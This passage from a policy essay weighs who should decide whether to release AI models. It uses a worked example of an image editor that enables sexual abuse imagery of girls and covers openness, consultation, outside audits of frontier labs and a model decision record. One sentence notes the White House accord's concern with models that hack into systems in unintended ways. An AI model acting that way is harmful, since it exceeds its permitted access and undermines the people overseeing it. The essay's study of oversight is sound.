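The essay mainly argues against gatekeepers. Zuckerberg rejects the idea that a few experts should decide what is best for humanity, because people disagree about what makes a good life. He wants safety to come from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity.

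That argument works only where people can defend themselves with the tool that others use to attack them. A girl with her own copy of the photo editor can't use it to stop a classmate from using his. Publishing the weights doesn't remove the gatekeeper either, because one company still makes an irreversible decision for 3 million people who had no say. Zuckerberg's list of risks includes job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons and government surveillance, but not sexual images. He writes that the strategy for biological and chemical risks should change if harmful examples emerge, and by that standard it should already have changed for image models.

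Meta also has commercial reasons to favour openness. It launched a new family of open-weight models on the day the essay appeared, and Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests the company may be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a reason to check which harms Zuckerberg leaves out, though it doesn't make him wrong.

AI Frontiers takes the more modest position that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure can reduce it. For the photo editor, a filter is such a measure, so someone who holds this view could oppose a ban on publishing the editor and still insist on the filter.

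Regulators can bind every company, which removes the excuse that a competitor will publish anyway. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. A photo editor could be much less advanced and escape such tests. Elected governments also answer to majorities, and the affected group is 1% of the population, many of them too young to vote. Outsiders may not know what officials check. Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models.

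The argument for giving affected groups a veto is that they bear the risk. With a veto, nobody could trade their losses for other people's $20 gains without their agreement. But someone would have to exercise the veto, and 3 million girls and young women will disagree among themselves. Vetoes could also leave the company with no permitted choice if, for example, girls could veto releasing a model and hospital patients could veto withholding it.

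Letting the group advise on a release without the power to block it avoids deadlock, but the company can ignore the advice. One compromise would let the group's representatives delay a release until the company had answered their objections in writing and explained why it had rejected any safer option. The photo editor's company would then have to explain why $2 per user outweighed 27,000 cases of abuse.

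### What public consultation has changed

Fortune (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with "broad stakeholder input". Developers have sought public input themselves several times. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to its written principles for the Claude 3 models. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 and then changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

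The disability principle shows that consulting the general public can help a specific group. But neither exercise covered whether to release a model, and there is no public evidence that this kind of consultation has stopped or changed a release. A representative sample is also a poor way to hear from a small group. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of the girls and young women at risk, and fewer if the organisers excluded minors.

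Legal duties to consult are weak. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which leaves it room to decide against consulting them. The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by requiring some organisations that use high-risk AI systems, mainly those providing public services, to identify which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm each faces. This duty falls on the organisation using the system, so it would not apply to a company that only publishes a photo editor's weights.

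### What the outside auditors will check

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

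The auditors' remit depends on what the controls cover. The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. It introduces the first three with the word "including", so a company could add harms to specific groups, but it doesn't have to. The auditor of xAI, a signatory and the developer of Grok, could correctly report that the company's controls against cyberattacks work without checking how many women Grok had digitally undressed. Several developers of widely used open-weight models, including Z.ai and Moonshot, did not sign.

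Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter standards might well bring it business. Even so, she is right to warn that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few risks for approval of the whole system.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for letting evaluators work inside a company, with access to its staff and documents, because outside tests allow only limited scrutiny of internal practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun working this way. At the photo editor's company, an evaluator with this access could read the abuse reports and check how staff had estimated the number of additional victims.

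*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should also examine "any significant incidents of real-world harm". That could bring harms to specific groups into an audit, if thousands of small cases together count as a significant incident.

An audit also achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Some companies may have fixed problems without saying so. The study counted only hazards that developers' own safety frameworks recognise, so it is weak evidence of how companies treat findings about image abuse.

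### A record for the photo editor

A written record lets other people check the reasoning, whoever makes the decision. Even AI Frontiers would accept a duty to document release decisions if one proved necessary. Commey recommends a memorandum that states the period considered, the groups affected, the evidence behind each estimate and the conditions for reopening the decision.

The record below covers the worked example, including the hosted version, which is worth $17 to each user. It assumes that 60% of added victims are at secondary school whichever version the company releases. The weighted totals use the earlier weight of 2.04 for victims' losses.

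| | No release | Hosted access | Filtered open weights | Unrestricted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' gains, $ million | 0 | 850 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Added victims | 0 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Added yearly risk, 600,000 at secondary school | 0 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Added yearly risk, other 2.4 million in the group | 0 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Net gain, unweighted, $ million | 0 | 835 | 825 | 250 |
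| Net gain, weighted, $ million | 0 | 819 | 747 | −533 |
| Ceiling of 0.2% on added risk | Passes | Passes | Fails for schoolgirls | Fails for both |

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Host the editor for six months, then decide whether to publish the filtered weights. Helplines and social networks get access a month before launch. |
| Reasons | Hosting has the highest total with and without weights. It is the only form of release within the ceiling for both groups, and the company can withdraw it. |
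| Baseline | Existing tools would harm about 45,000 people in the year anyway. The plausible range is 35,000 to 55,000. |
| Who loses from hosting | People who cannot upload private photographs or lack a reliable connection. The company has no count of them. |
| Consultation | Two victims' charities asked for a way to report images without opening an account. The company added one. |
| Company's own interest | Hosting earns $70 million, more than any other option. |
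| Dissent | One reviewer would publish the filtered weights now, because the $17 is a guess and filtering has the higher unweighted total if the true figure is below $16.80. Another would release nothing, because no number of small gains justifies 600 cases of abuse. |
| Review | After six months, or earlier if estimated added victims pass 300, another company publishes a similar unfiltered editor, or testers manage to undo the filter. The head of safety is responsible. |

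The company should include its own profit in the record because the option it chose also earns it the most. Readers will then know to check the $17 figure carefully. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep safety information secret, but little in this record would help anyone make an abusive image, so the company could publish nearly all of it.

Commey suggests other triggers for a review, such as a large drop in the cost of running a model or a failure to deliver promised protections. Once the weights are public, a review can change only later versions and the help victims get.

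A record can be bad even if every statement in it is defensible. For the unrestricted editor, the company might write that the model supports creativity and small businesses, that it adds a yearly risk of 0.01%, and that releasing it is better than not releasing it. This record doesn't quantify the benefits, so nobody can compare them with the $750 million of harm. The 0.01% is a national average, but the risk for girls at secondary school is 3%. The only alternative considered is not releasing the model, so a reader wouldn't learn that a filter could prevent 27,000 cases for $2 per user.

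Other warning signs are easier to miss. An estimate of added victims may be given without a range, or the company may have tested a safeguard without letting anyone try to remove it. A promise to review the decision means little if nobody is responsible for the review and no result would change the outcome. Unanimous agreement on such uncertain figures is also a reason to ask who took part in the decision.
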